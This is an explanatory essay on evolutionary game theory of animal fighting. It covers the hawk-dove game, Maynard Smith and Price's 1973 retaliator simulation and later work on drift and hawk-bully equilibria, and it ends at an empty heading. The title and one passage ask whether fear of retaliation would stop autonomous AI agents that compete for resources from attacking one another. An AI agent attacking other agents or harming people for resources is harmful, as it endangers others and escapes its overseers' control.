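# Retaliation and punishment in evolutionary models of animal conflict, and whether they would restrain AI agents

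## Why animals hold back, and how game theory models a fight

Evolutionary game theory is the study of traits whose success depends on what the rest of the population does. Fighting is the classic case, because attacking works well among animals that run away and badly among animals that attack too. The field grew rapidly in biology after John Maynard Smith and George Price published *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They asked why animals of the same species so rarely do each other serious harm when they fight. They answered that an animal that attacks in earnest risks retaliation, so restraint benefits the individual that shows it. Later biologists have revised that answer substantially, but they still use the method.

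In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but a buck will not strike when his opponent turns and exposes a flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx are so long and point so far backward that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. These examples are puzzling because a male that beats his rivals wins mates, rank or territory and leaves more offspring, so one might expect natural selection to have given males the deadliest possible weapons and the readiness to use them.

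Price was especially fascinated by deer antlers, which take a lot of resources to grow but make poor weapons against another deer, because the branches of one pair catch the branches of the other. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, quotes Price's remark that branched antlers would not protect a deer in this way against an unbranched antler pointing forward. So why has no deer evolved one?

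Maynard Smith and Price called such fighting "limited war". *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, a 2024 paper, separates two observations that the phrase covers. Animals often settle conflicts by ritual, with little or no contact, and even when they fight hard, their weapons may be too clumsy to injure. The early models deal with the ritual conflicts.

### The good of the species

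In the 1950s and 1960s, most biologists would have said that animals hold back because unrestrained fighting harms the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes Julian Huxley as saying that the use of dangerous weapons "would militate against the survival of the species". The ethologist Konrad Lorenz made a similar argument in *On Aggression*.

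It is hard to explain how restraint could persist because it benefits the group. Suppose every buck in a herd fights by the rules except one, born with a disposition to gore exposed flanks. He wins his contests and fathers more than his share of fawns, and his sons inherit the disposition. The herd as a whole may suffer, but his line still spreads within it. For restraint to survive because it benefits the group, groups with gorers in them would have to die out faster than gorers multiply within groups. Biologists call this group selection. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule it out, but they thought it effective only in rather special circumstances, and so a weak explanation for elaborate anatomy and behaviour found in many species. They wanted to know whether restraint could benefit the restrained animal itself.

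William Hamilton, who had worked out how selection acts through relatives, pointed out in 1971 that a very aggressive animal may injure its own close kin. Frank objects that this explains restraint only where neighbours are related closely enough, and often they are not. John Price (no relation to George) noticed in a 1969 paper on depression that individuals who never yield will win every ritual encounter with those who do, and asked why yielding had not died out. Part of his answer was that two non-yielders who meet are likely to kill each other. Yielding and refusing to yield therefore each do better when most others do the opposite, which is the central idea of the hawk-dove game described below.

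### A debt to the Cold War

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists were slow to take it up. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history drawn from the recollections of early workers, its first heavy users were applied mathematicians at Cold War institutes, above all the RAND Corporation, which advised the US armed forces. Social scientists followed in the mid-1950s. One of them, the economist Thomas Schelling, analysed how two nuclear powers might each refrain from attacking because the other could respond in kind.

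Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, suggest that this thinking reached animal behaviour through Price, and there is good biographical evidence for this. The curriculum vitae that Frank reprints shows that Price worked on the atomic bomb project as a young chemist, and that from 1957 to 1961 he was trying to write a book, *No Easy Way*, on what the United States should do about Russia and China. He never finished it because the world kept changing faster than he could write. In a 1969 grant proposal, he noted that his theory of animal combat had much in common with game models of limited war. The 1973 paper cites no work on deterrence or game theory, but it compares the line between harmless and dangerous tactics in animals to that between conventional and nuclear weapons.

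Price had first put the idea into a manuscript about antlers, which he sent to the journal *Nature* in August 1968, according to the abstract of *Birth of the first ESS* (2011). Maynard Smith was the referee. He recalled in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, that the manuscript was fifty pages long and that its message was "the argument against attacking somebody is he might hit back". *Nature* wanted something shorter, which Price never supplied. Maynard Smith then spent three months in Chicago turning the idea into mathematics. When he came to cite Price, he found that the idea had not been published, and he tracked Price down in London.

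Maynard Smith said in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price* that Price contributed the argument from retaliation, which was purely verbal, and that he himself contributed the game theory and the definition of stability. But Price may already have had part of the idea of stability. In his 1969 proposal, as Frank summarises it, he judged a system of behaviour by whether individuals who behaved slightly differently could spread within it.

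### Contests, payoffs and stable strategies

A *contest* is an encounter in which two individuals want the same resource. The *payoff* to each is how much the contest raises or lowers its expected reproductive success. Game theorists who study people find it hard to measure money, injury and death on one scale. Maynard Smith thought this was easier in biology, at least in principle, because every outcome can be measured by its effect on the number of offspring. The value of a resource is therefore the number of offspring it adds. For a bird that wins a territory, that is the number of young it can raise there minus the number it could have raised in the next best place.

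To *escalate* is to move from harmless display to fighting that can injure. A *strategy* is a rule for when to display, escalate or retreat, given what has happened so far. Classical game theory works out what a reasonable player would do against another reasonable player, but Maynard Smith said in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory* that an animal is probably very stupid. An animal inherits its strategy and doesn't need to understand it. Strategies that lead to more offspring become more common.

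So the thing to look for is a strategy that stays common once it is common. Maynard Smith and Price named it an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. Write E(S, T) for the expected payoff to an individual that follows S against an opponent that follows T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S), and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

In words: either the newcomer does worse against the common type than the common type does against itself, or the two do equally well there and the common type does better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other. To see where the conditions come from, let a small share ε of the population follow T. The advantage of S over T is

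(1 − ε) [E(S, S) − E(T, S)] + ε [E(S, T) − E(T, T)].

When ε is tiny, nearly everyone's opponent follows S, so the first bracket determines whether selection favors S or T. If that bracket is zero, the second determines it. If both are zero, selection doesn't act on T, and its share rises or falls by chance. This is *neutral drift*, and it can greatly affect a population of peaceful animals.

An ESS is stable only against the alternatives included in the model. A game can have several ESSs, in which case the population's starting point determines where it ends up, or none, as in rock-paper-scissors. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that a game with two pure strategies always has an ESS, trivial cases aside, and constructed a game with three that has none. A simulated population playing such a game cycled without settling.

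The definition also doesn't describe how a population changes when it is away from a stable point. Theorists model this with the *replicator dynamics*, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives them as follows. Let p be the share of the population that follows some strategy, W the average reproductive success of those individuals (a baseline plus their payoffs from contests), and W̄ the average over everyone. In the next generation the share is pW/W̄, a change of p(W − W̄)/W̄. For example, if 10% of the population follows a strategy that does 5% better than average, its share rises to 10.5%. When the change per generation is small, it can be treated as continuous, which gives dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄. A strategy's share grows when it does better than average, shrinks when it does worse, and stays constant when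 it does equally well. According to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, this is still the most widely used equation in the field.

### The hawk-dove game

The simplest model of a fight has two strategies. A *hawk* always escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A *dove* displays, and retreats if attacked. Maynard Smith recalled inventing the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when the two words were in fashion. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* dates the hawk-dove game to a 1976 paper. Many accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, place it in the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that the main model there was instead a computer simulation that included retaliation. That model called the dove "Mouse" because Price, by then intensely religious,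 objected to the word "dove".

Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a dangerous fight, and suppose that all individuals have the same *fighting ability*, meaning the same chance of winning if it comes to that. Take V = 10 and C = 50. Four kinds of encounter are possible:

- A hawk that meets a hawk fights until one of them is injured. Half the time it wins V and half the time it loses C, so on average it gets (V − C)/2, which is −20.
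- A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, V = 10, without a fight.
- A dove that meets a hawk leaves at once, with no prize and no wound. Its payoff is 0.
- Two doves share the resource, or each wins half the time, for an average of V/2 = 5. The model ignores the time they spend displaying.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −20 | V = 10 |
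| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 5 |

Neither strategy can hold the population alone. Among doves, who average 5, a lone hawk collects 10 from every contest. Among hawks, who average −20, a lone dove comes away with 0, which is much better. Each type does well when it is rare, so the population should settle at a mixture in which the two do equally well. Let p be the share of hawks. Then

- a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average;
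- a dove earns (1 − p)V/2.

If we set these equal and multiply by 2, we get p(V − C) + (1 − p)V = 0, which simplifies to V − pC = 0, so **p = V/C**. With V = 10 and C = 50, 20% of the population are hawks. Doves then average 0.8 × 5 = 4, and hawks average 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4.

If the mixture is disturbed, it returns to 20% hawks. At 10% hawks, a hawk averages 7 and a dove 4.5, so hawks increase. At 30%, a hawk averages only 1 and a dove 3.5, so hawks decline. The arithmetic is the same whether one animal in five is always a hawk or every animal plays hawk in a fifth of its contests. The second reading shows why an ESS needs its second condition. Every strategy earns 4 against an opponent that plays hawk a fifth of the time, so the first condition gives only a tie. But if a mutant plays hawk with some other probability q, the common strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant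 does against itself, by (C/2)(V/C − q)². This margin is 1 for a pure dove and 16 for a pure hawk.

Everyone in this population would be better off if all were doves, since the average payoff would then be 5 instead of 4. Injuries account for the difference. Two hawks meet in 4% of contests, and one of them loses 50 points to injury, so the average loss is 2 points per contest, or 1 per contestant. No individual can recover that point by changing its own behaviour, and hawks could invade a population made up only of doves. Mark Ridley, reviewing Maynard Smith's 1982 book in the London Review of Books (*Evolution and Theory of Games*), observed that the stable mixture need not be the one that is best for the species. An explanation based on the good of the species would wrongly predict no hawks at all.

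The amount of restraint in the game depends entirely on V and C. If the prize rises to 40, the stable share of hawks is 80%, and 64% of contests are dangerous fights. If it rises above 50, the doves disappear, because a hawk gains on average when it fights another hawk, while a dove that meets a hawk still gets nothing.

The hawk-dove game limits aggression without removing it. When 20% of the animals are hawks, 32% of contests end with a hawk chasing off a dove at no risk. The game also contains no retaliation. Doves never hit back, and hawks attack whatever the other side does, so the only risk in attacking is meeting another hawk. Price's idea requires an animal that stays peaceful until its opponent attacks and then fights back. People now ask whether that idea carries over to AI agents, because companies are letting large numbers of them act on their own and compete for the same resources.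 The prospect of retaliation is one thing that might stop them from attacking one another.

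## How retaliation makes attack unprofitable: the 1973 model

Price's argument requires an animal that is peaceful until attacked and then dangerous. Such an animal first appeared in the computer simulation that Maynard Smith and Price published in 1973. Price had already tried to simulate fights on his own but, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, had trouble finding strategies that held up against small disturbances. Maynard Smith solved the computing problems and wrote the paper. In *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sigmund (2005) calls the simulation one of the most successful early examples of agent-based modelling, in which a computer gives each individual a simple rule and simulates their encounters.

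### A contest, move by move

Two animals take turns. On each turn an animal can make a conventional move, make a dangerous move, or retreat. For the snakes that wrestle without biting, wrestling is conventional and biting is dangerous. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. A retreat ends the contest, and the other animal wins.

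The model has only two kinds of fighting tactics, conventional and dangerous. Maynard Smith and Price knew that real fights vary by degrees, but they thought a sharp line between the two kinds was realistic. It is probably easier for genes to produce a snake that never uses its fangs in a fight than one that uses them only up to a certain intensity.

A *probe* is a dangerous move that opens the contest or answers a conventional move. An animal *retaliates* if it answers a probe with a dangerous move. The paper prints one simulated contest in full. Each animal made eleven conventional moves. On its twelfth turn the first animal attacked, the second hit back, and both returned to conventional moves. On its twentieth turn the first animal attacked again, and the second retreated. The second animal's strategy was to hit back unless seriously injured, so the last attack must have seriously injured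 it.

All the animals have the same fighting ability and differ only in strategy. They also have no memory of earlier contests. Retaliation in this model is therefore always a reply within the same fight, and an animal that attacks today gets no worse treatment tomorrow. The five strategies are:

- **Dove** (the paper's Mouse) never makes a dangerous move. If attacked, it retreats at once, before the attack can seriously injure it. Otherwise it displays until the contest has lasted a set number of moves, then gives up.
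- **Hawk**, as in the hawk-dove game, makes only dangerous moves.
- **Bully** attacks if it has the first move or if its opponent has just made a conventional move. It answers a dangerous move with a conventional one, and retreats when the opponent makes a second dangerous move.
- **Retaliator** makes conventional moves for as long as its opponent does, up to the same limit as the dove, but answers a dangerous move with a dangerous move.
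- **Prober-retaliator** behaves like a retaliator, except that 5% of the time it attacks an opponent that has done nothing dangerous. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional moves. If not, it keeps attacking.

The winner of a contest gets 60 points. A seriously injured animal loses 100. A dangerous move that doesn't cause serious injury leaves a scratch, and the scratched animal loses 2. Long contests waste time and energy, so each animal that escapes serious injury also gets a bonus for time saved, from 0 after the longest possible contest up to 20 after a very short one. An animal that retreats unhurt loses no points, because the model represents a species in which males have more than one chance to mate.

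Five strategies make fifteen possible pairings, and the computer played 2,000 contests of each. These are the average payoffs:

| Payoff to | against retaliator | against dove | against hawk | against bully | against prober-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| Dove | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | 80.0 | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
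| Bully | 11.9 | 80.0 | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| Prober-retaliator | 26.9 | 56.7 | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

### What an attacker earns among retaliators

Each column of the table gives the payoffs against one type of opponent. In a population made up almost entirely of retaliators, nearly every opponent is a retaliator, so the retaliator column gives the payoffs that matter. A newcomer can spread if its payoff in that column is higher than the retaliator's.

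Two retaliators never start a dangerous fight. They display for the full length of the contest, so neither gets a time bonus, and each wins about half the time. A win is worth 60, so each should average about 30, and the simulated average was 29.0. A dove facing retaliators behaves exactly as they do and also averages 29.0.

When a hawk attacks, the retaliator returns every blow until one of them is seriously injured. The hawk gains 60 points about half the time and loses 100 about half the time, which averages −20. Scratches subtract roughly another 9 points, and the bonus for winning quickly adds about as much. The hawk's average in the simulation was −18.1. If it had displayed instead, it would have averaged 29.0, so attacking lowered its score by about 47 points per contest.

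A bully does better than a hawk because it attacks, takes a blow in return, and gives way when a second one comes. Occasionally it injures the retaliator and wins, and occasionally it is injured before it can leave. Usually it leaves scratched and without the prize, but with most of the time bonus. Its average payoff is 11.9, less than half of what peaceful animals get. Prober-retaliators come closest to the peaceful payoff, at 26.9. They attack rarely and stop when the opponent hits back, but each probe exposes them to a dangerous blow and gains them little.

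None of the other four strategies would be safe from invasion if it were common:

- Among doves, hawks and bullies earn 80.0, which is the prize plus the whole time bonus.
- Among hawks, who average −19.5, a dove earns 19.5 and a bully 4.9.
- Bullies average 41.5 among themselves, more than the members of any other uniform population, because the one that moves first wins within a few moves. But a hawk, which doesn't back down, earns 74.6 from them.
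- Among prober-retaliators, a plain retaliator has a slight advantage, 23.1 to 21.9.

Maynard Smith and Price called the retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it, "though Mouse does equally well". That tie soon brought the claim into question. They called the prober-retaliator almost an ESS, and expected the population to become mainly retaliators and prober-retaliators, with mutation keeping the other types present in small numbers.

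The balance between retaliators and prober-retaliators depends on the share of doves, because probing raises an animal's score only against opponents that don't hit back. Against a dove, a prober-retaliator earns 27.7 points more than a retaliator does, and the average scores imply that it wins about five of every six such contests. Against a retaliator, it earns 2.1 points less than another retaliator would. The gain outweighs the loss once doves make up more than 7% of the population (2.1/(2.1 + 27.7)). Maynard Smith and Price noted that real populations always contain some animals that behave like doves because they are young, old, sick or injured, so some probing should be common even where most animals hit back.

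Under the payoffs in the table, a population of only hawks and doves would end up with 57% hawks. Once retaliators are common, hawks lose so much that only new mutations keep them in the population.

### The price of hitting back

A retaliator that meets a hawk scores −22.3, the lowest payoff in the table. A dove that meets a hawk scores 19.5, nearly all of it for the time it saves by leaving at once. A retaliator therefore scores about 42 points less by hitting back at a hawk than it would by running away.

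The retaliator even comes out slightly behind the hawk it is fighting. Because it waits for the other side to attack, the hawk always gets in the first dangerous blow. When each blow has a 10% chance of ending the fight, the side that strikes first wins 10 fights out of 19, or 53%. (Those odds alone would put the hawk about 8 points ahead of the retaliator. The simulated gap is only about 4, probably by chance: each fight ends in either a large gain or a large loss, so an average over 2,000 fights can easily be 2 points off.)

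So retaliators don't prosper by beating hawks. They prosper because they seldom meet any. Suppose that 1% of a population are hawks and the rest are retaliators. A retaliator gets into a dangerous fight in one contest out of a hundred, and averages

0.99 × 29.0 + 0.01 × (−22.3) = 28.5.

A hawk gets into a dangerous fight in every contest, and its average payoff is −18.1. Each fight hurts both sides about equally, but hawks get into a hundred times as many fights as retaliators. In a population of only these two types, retaliators have the higher average payoff until about 94% of the animals are hawks.

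Hitting back benefits an animal immediately when the opponent is a bully. A retaliator's payoff against a bully is 57.1, while a dove's is only 19.5, because the bully retreats from an animal that fights back and chases off one that doesn't. Whether retaliation does the retaliator more good than harm within a single contest therefore depends on whether the attacker will retreat. A retaliator in the simulation can't tell which attackers will. It inherits a rule of hitting back whoever the opponent is, and the model does not explain why an animal able to choose would carry out a threat so harmful to itself.

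Real animals may be more flexible than those in the model. The best reply to a hawk is to leave immediately, so Maynard Smith and Price reasoned that animals able to recognise reckless opponents would avoid them, which would make it useful to look reckless. Some threat displays do look like uncontrollable rage. But if most of the rage were fake, selection would favour animals that ignored it, and the advantage would go to a sign of madness that sane animals could not fake. They suggested that musth in elephants might be an example. At intervals, an adult male becomes violent and a dark fluid runs down his face from glands at his temples. Other elephants avoid him, and he may hold a higher rank for some time afterwards.

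### The same argument with three strategies

The simulation's numbers depend on scratches, time bonuses and the order of moves, but a smaller game without these details leads to the same conclusion. It adds the retaliator to the hawk-dove game and treats each contest as a single encounter. A retaliator behaves like a hawk against hawks and like a dove against everyone else. *Extension to any number of strategies* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) traces this game to Maynard Smith's 1982 book. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017) gives the payoffs in general form. The numbers in brackets are for V = 10 and C = 50.

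| Payoff to | against hawk | against dove | against retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 (−20) | V (10) | (V − C)/2 (−20) |
| Dove | 0 (0) | V/2 (5) | V/2 (5) |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 (−20) | V/2 (5) | V/2 (5) |

In a population of retaliators, a peaceful animal earns V/2 and a hawk earns (V − C)/2. The hawk is worse off by C/2, or 25 points here, regardless of the resource's value. An attacker wins half its fights against equally strong retaliators, but it would also win half the contests by displaying, so fighting adds only the risk of injury.

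The game also shows how many retaliators it takes to make attack unprofitable. Suppose that a share r of a peaceful population are retaliators and the rest are doves, and that a single hawk appears. It averages

(1 − r)V + r(V − C)/2,

while everyone else averages V/2. The hawk does worse than the others when r is greater than V/(V + C). With V = 10 and C = 50 that is one sixth, so five animals out of six could be doves and attacking still wouldn't pay. If the prize were worth 40, the necessary share would be 44%.

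A retaliator still loses 20 points by hitting back against a hawk, whereas a dove facing a hawk loses nothing. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm point out that retaliators earn less than doves in any mixture of the three types that includes hawks, and exactly as much when there are no hawks.

Retaliators' success therefore depends heavily on whom they meet. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm simulated the game with V = 2 and C = 4. Retaliators tended to disappear when opponents met at random and players occasionally switched strategies by chance. But they came to make up about half the population when players sat on a grid, played only their neighbours and copied whichever neighbour did best. Neighbours on a grid often end up with the same strategy, so retaliators there mostly meet other retaliators. A cluster of retaliators is also harder to break up than a cluster of doves, which hawks easily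 invade, or a cluster of hawks, which doves easily invade.

Retaliators also have to hit back reliably. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues modeled animals that sometimes acted out another strategy by mistake. In their worked example, hawks took over when a retaliator acted as a retaliator less than half the time. They chose the error rates for illustration, and the other types also made frequent mistakes, so the exact threshold has no special meaning. The rule is simple enough to follow without a brain, since some microbes attack only when attacked, according to Kleshnina, McKerral and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*.

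### How peaceful contests end

Both versions of the model assume that two peaceful animals can settle who gets the resource. Maynard Smith pointed out a year later that the conclusion about retaliation depends on this assumption. He saw no problem with it when rivals test their strength safely, as deer do when they lock antlers and push, because the stronger and healthier animal wins. But many displays involve no contact, and the winner is the animal that keeps displaying longer.

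The 1973 paper has a second model for such cases, the *war of attrition*. Each animal is prepared to bear a certain cost in time and energy, and the contest ends when the less persistent one gives up. Both have then paid the same amount. No fixed limit can be stable, because a mutant that persisted slightly longer would win every time. In the stable population the limits vary at random, and the probability density of a limit x is

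p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V).

The average limit is V, and the lower of two such limits averages V/2. Each animal therefore spends an average of V/2 per contest, which equals its expected winnings, so its average payoff is zero.

If retaliators settled their contests this way, with V = 10 and C = 50, they would average 0 instead of 5 from peaceful contests. A hawk among them would still average −20, so attacking would still be the worse choice. But this would now depend on the value of the resource. If V were greater than C, a hawk would average more than zero, and fighting would be better than waiting.

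### Threats need force behind them

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that selection among individuals is enough to explain why animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind, if they answer an escalated attack by escalating in return. They argued that restraint benefits the animal that shows it because retaliation makes hawks less successful and because an animal that retreats unhurt may mate later. They expected the result to hold under moderate changes to the model's numbers, but not under very large ones, such as making a single blow almost certain to injure. Maynard Smith later acknowledged that the biologist Valerius Geist had stressed the importance of retaliation in 1966.

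The paper's summary adds that limited war benefits the species as well as the individual. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* describes this wording as a compromise. Maynard Smith consistently argued for individual selection, while Price thought that many traits that seem to benefit only the group would also turn out to benefit the individual.

The model also predicts when animals will avoid physical contact altogether. In some species any physical fight is dangerous. Cattle, for example, can't easily fight at a safe level because they have very dangerous horns and charge clumsily. If every physical attack counts as a dangerous move, retaliators will only threaten one another from a distance, and cattle do stomp, paw and bellow a great deal. Cats were harder to explain, since they have dangerous teeth and claws but do fight, usually without killing each other. Maynard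 Smith and Price guessed that cats recognise many levels of danger and raise the level only a little at a time, so a fight has to escalate repeatedly before it becomes deadly.

But Maynard Smith and Price denied that fighting could become *wholly* symbolic, with no physical aggression or other sanction behind the threats. If every animal bellowed and none would fight, a mutant that ignored the bellowing would spread like a hawk among doves. Displays can settle contests only as long as ignoring them reduces an animal's reproductive success. In the simulation, it does so because retaliators counterattack.

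## How a peaceful population can unravel

A population of retaliators is so peaceful that its members almost never have to retaliate. An animal born without the habit of hitting back does as well as the others, so natural selection does not remove it. Over many generations such animals can become common by chance, and attacking then becomes advantageous again.

### The tie between doves and retaliators

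In the 1973 payoff table, doves and retaliators average 29.0 against themselves and each other. To be an ESS, a strategy must score higher than a newcomer when both play against that strategy or, if they tie there, when both play against the newcomer. The retaliator ties with the dove in both cases, so by the strict definition it is not an ESS. The two also tie in the three-strategy game, where each averages V/2.

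Maynard Smith and Price could have seen this from their own paper. They called the retaliator an ESS using a rough definition, which requires only that no mutant do better. They give the exact definition later, in the part on contests without injury, and explain that a tie matters because a mutant that does as well as the common type can increase by drift until mutants often meet one another.

When a type's share of the population changes only by drift, its share is on average the same in the next generation as in this one. A type with share x therefore has a probability of x/y of reaching some higher share y before it dies out. In a population of 1,000 retaliators, the descendants of a single dove have one chance in 250 of ever making up a quarter of the population. Most dove mutants' descendants therefore die out before they become common, but mutation keeps producing new doves, and given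 enough time the descendants of one of them will become common. Animals that behave like doves because they are young or ill add to the number of doves without any drift.

### How many doves let the attackers in

Suppose that a share d of the population are doves and the rest are retaliators. Everyone averages 29.0. A rare attacker that earns A against doves and B against retaliators averages dA + (1 − d)B, so it spreads when

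d > (29.0 − B)/(A − B).

| Attacker | against a retaliator (B) | against a dove (A) | spreads when doves exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prober-retaliator | 26.9 | 56.7 | 7% |
| Bully | 11.9 | 80.0 | 25% |
| Hawk | −18.1 | 80.0 | 48% |

Maynard Smith and Price gave the first figure, and the others follow from their table in the same way. Cautious attackers suffer little when an opponent hits back, so they need fewer doves in the population to succeed and can invade before other attackers do.

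In the three-strategy game, a share V/(V + C) of retaliators is enough to deter hawks, so hawks can spread only when doves exceed C/(V + C) of the population. With V = 10 and C = 50, that threshold is 83%.

Bullies are harder to keep out than hawks. In a game this simple, a bully takes V from a dove and neither gains nor loses against a retaliator, so it averages dV, where d is the share of doves. Everyone else averages V/2, so bullies spread when d exceeds one half. More dangerous weapons, which raise C, let a population contain a larger share of doves before hawks can spread. They don't change the threshold for bullies, which leave before the serious fighting starts.

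### What the first attackers do to the doves

Doves and retaliators do equally well until attackers arrive, and then the type of attacker determines which does better. In the 1973 table, a retaliator scores 37.6 points more than a dove does against a bully and 5.9 more against a prober-retaliator, but 41.8 fewer against a hawk.

So the population can correct itself to some extent. When doves drift above 7%, prober-retaliators begin to spread. Their probes reduce the doves' success more than the retaliators', so the doves decline and probing loses its advantage. If there are no prober-retaliators, bullies reduce the doves instead, more harshly, once doves pass 25%. In both cases retaliators recover their lost share of the population, provided that enough of them remain when the prober-retaliators or bullies begin to spread.

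If doves reach 48% of the population before any other attacker appears, hawks can invade. They make retaliation a losing strategy, so they don't restore the population's earlier balance. Hawks also do very well against bullies, earning 74.6 points per contest, so a large outbreak of bullies can make it easier for hawks to invade.

### The mixture of hawks and bullies

In 1975 J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves published a correction to the original claim. According to *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976), Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome for the same set of strategies, a mixture of hawks and bullies.

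The mixture follows from the table. Let h be the share of hawks and 1 − h the share of bullies. The two do equally well when

−19.5h + 74.6(1 − h) = 4.9h + 41.5(1 − h),

which gives h = 33.1/57.5, or 58%. Hawks and bullies then both average 20.4. The mixture restores itself if disturbed, since bullies do better than hawks when hawks are too common and hawks do better when bullies are.

None of the other three strategies can invade this mixture while rare. A dove in this population averages 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4. The retaliator does worst mainly because it scores the lowest of all five types against hawks, which always strike first. It usually beats bullies, but a hawk beats them faster and more often. Arriving retaliators would outscore the residents only if they made up at least 21% of the combined population. The dove scores within a point of the residents,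 and a gap that small could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 2,000 simulated contests. The mixture's resistance to doves is therefore less certain than its resistance to retaliators.

In this population, a third of all contests are between two hawks and last until one is seriously injured. In about half, a hawk meets a bully, and the bully usually gives way. The average payoff is 20.4, compared with 29.0 among retaliators, yet no individual can do better by behaving differently.

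Accounts differ on what Gale and Eaves proved. Maynard Smith and Parker treated retaliation as one ESS and the mixture of hawks and bullies as another, and thought that the behaviour of a species' ancestors would determine which one it reached. Richard Dawkins, who had repeated the 1973 claim in *The Selfish Gene*, withdrew it in an endnote to the 1989 edition. He wrote that doves can drift into a population of retaliators and that the true ESS is the mixture of hawks and bullies.

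On the published payoffs, Dawkins is right about the definition, because the mixture passes the test against every other strategy in the table and the retaliator doesn't. But the retaliator fails only because it ties exactly with the dove, and Maynard Smith and Parker's description becomes correct if doves are at even a slight disadvantage. In both accounts, the same weapons and the same prize can support a peaceful population or a violent one, which matters more than the disagreement.

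### Which outcome a population reaches

The definition of an ESS doesn't determine which of two stable outcomes will evolve. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman criticize much work in the field on this point, arguing that showing a population would stay in some state does not show that evolution would ever bring it there. They also distinguish two levels of stability. A state is *asymptotically stable* if a population pushed slightly away from it returns, and *Lyapunov stable* if the population stays close but may not return. The hawk-bully mixture is asymptotically stable, but a population of retaliators is only Lyapunov stable, because nothing pulls it back after a few doves appear.

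*Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, by the mathematician Zeeman, proves that under the replicator dynamics every ESS attracts all populations close enough to it. Zeeman called the retaliator "only a weak attractor" and traced the weakness to the game itself. He defined a game as stable if any sufficiently small change in its payoffs leaves the overall pattern of evolution unchanged, and showed that a stable game has at most one resting point at which a given set of strategies coexist. Doves and retaliators can coexist in any proportion, so the game is unstable, and a small change in payoffs can eliminate the whole line of peaceful mixtures.

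The outcome of the three-strategy game depends on the starting mix, and Kleshnina and colleagues describe two possibilities. If the population starts with enough retaliators, the hawks die out and it settles into some mix of doves and retaliators. If it starts with too few, the retaliators die out instead, leaving the familiar mix of hawks and doves in which the share of hawks is V/C.

For V = 10 and C = 50, one can work out exactly where the boundary lies. Let u be the number of hawks per dove and v the number of retaliators per dove. A retaliator earns 20 points less than a dove against a hawk and the same as a dove against anyone else, so v falls whenever hawks are present. Dividing the growth rate of u by that of v gives

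du/dv = u/v + 5/4 − 1/(4v),

and the solutions are u = 1/4 + (5/4)v ln v + Kv, where the starting mix fixes the constant K. The hawks die out if K is below about 0.76 and v starts above 0.2. Otherwise v falls towards zero and u settles at 1/4, which is the mixture with 20% hawks.

Suppose a population is half retaliators and half doves, and hawks arrive from elsewhere until they make up 20% of the total. Attacking is a losing strategy, so the hawks die out. Before they do, the retaliators fight them while the doves run away, and retaliators fall from 50% of the population to 37%. If hawks arrive again in the same proportion, the retaliators die out instead, and the population settles at 20% hawks and 80% doves. The average payoff falls from 5 to 4.

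In this game, everyone benefits when hawks disappear, but only retaliators suffer losses from fighting them. Each outbreak of hawks therefore leaves doves with a larger share of the population and retaliators with a smaller one.

Larger sets of strategies behave less predictably. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, applied the replicator dynamics to all five types from the 1973 paper. They replaced the simulated averages with simple payoffs for gaining the object, wasting time and suffering injury, and assumed only how these payoffs rank. They also defined the prober-retaliator differently, so that it fought a retaliator in earnest but retreated if the opponent attacked first.

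When the object was worth more than the time spent displaying for it, every population that began with all five types moved towards retaliators. Doves then increased by chance until other types could invade, and the population left the peaceful state and might go through a whole cycle before returning. Schuster and colleagues found no alternative outcome in which the population consisted of hawks and bullies.

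Their result differs from Gale and Eaves's because the payoffs differ. In one of their numerical examples, the object is worth 6 and an injury subtracts 10, which gives a mixture of 60% hawks and 40% bullies with an average payoff of 1.2. A retaliator entering that mixture does as well as a hawk against both types, so it also earns exactly 1.2 and can drift in. As retaliators become more common, they do better than the hawks and replace them. In the 1973 table, hawks do better than retaliators against both hawks and bullies, which keeps retaliators out. Whether a peaceful or violent population lasts can therefore depend on whether two strategies earn exactly the same payoff.

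### Giving retaliators an advantage

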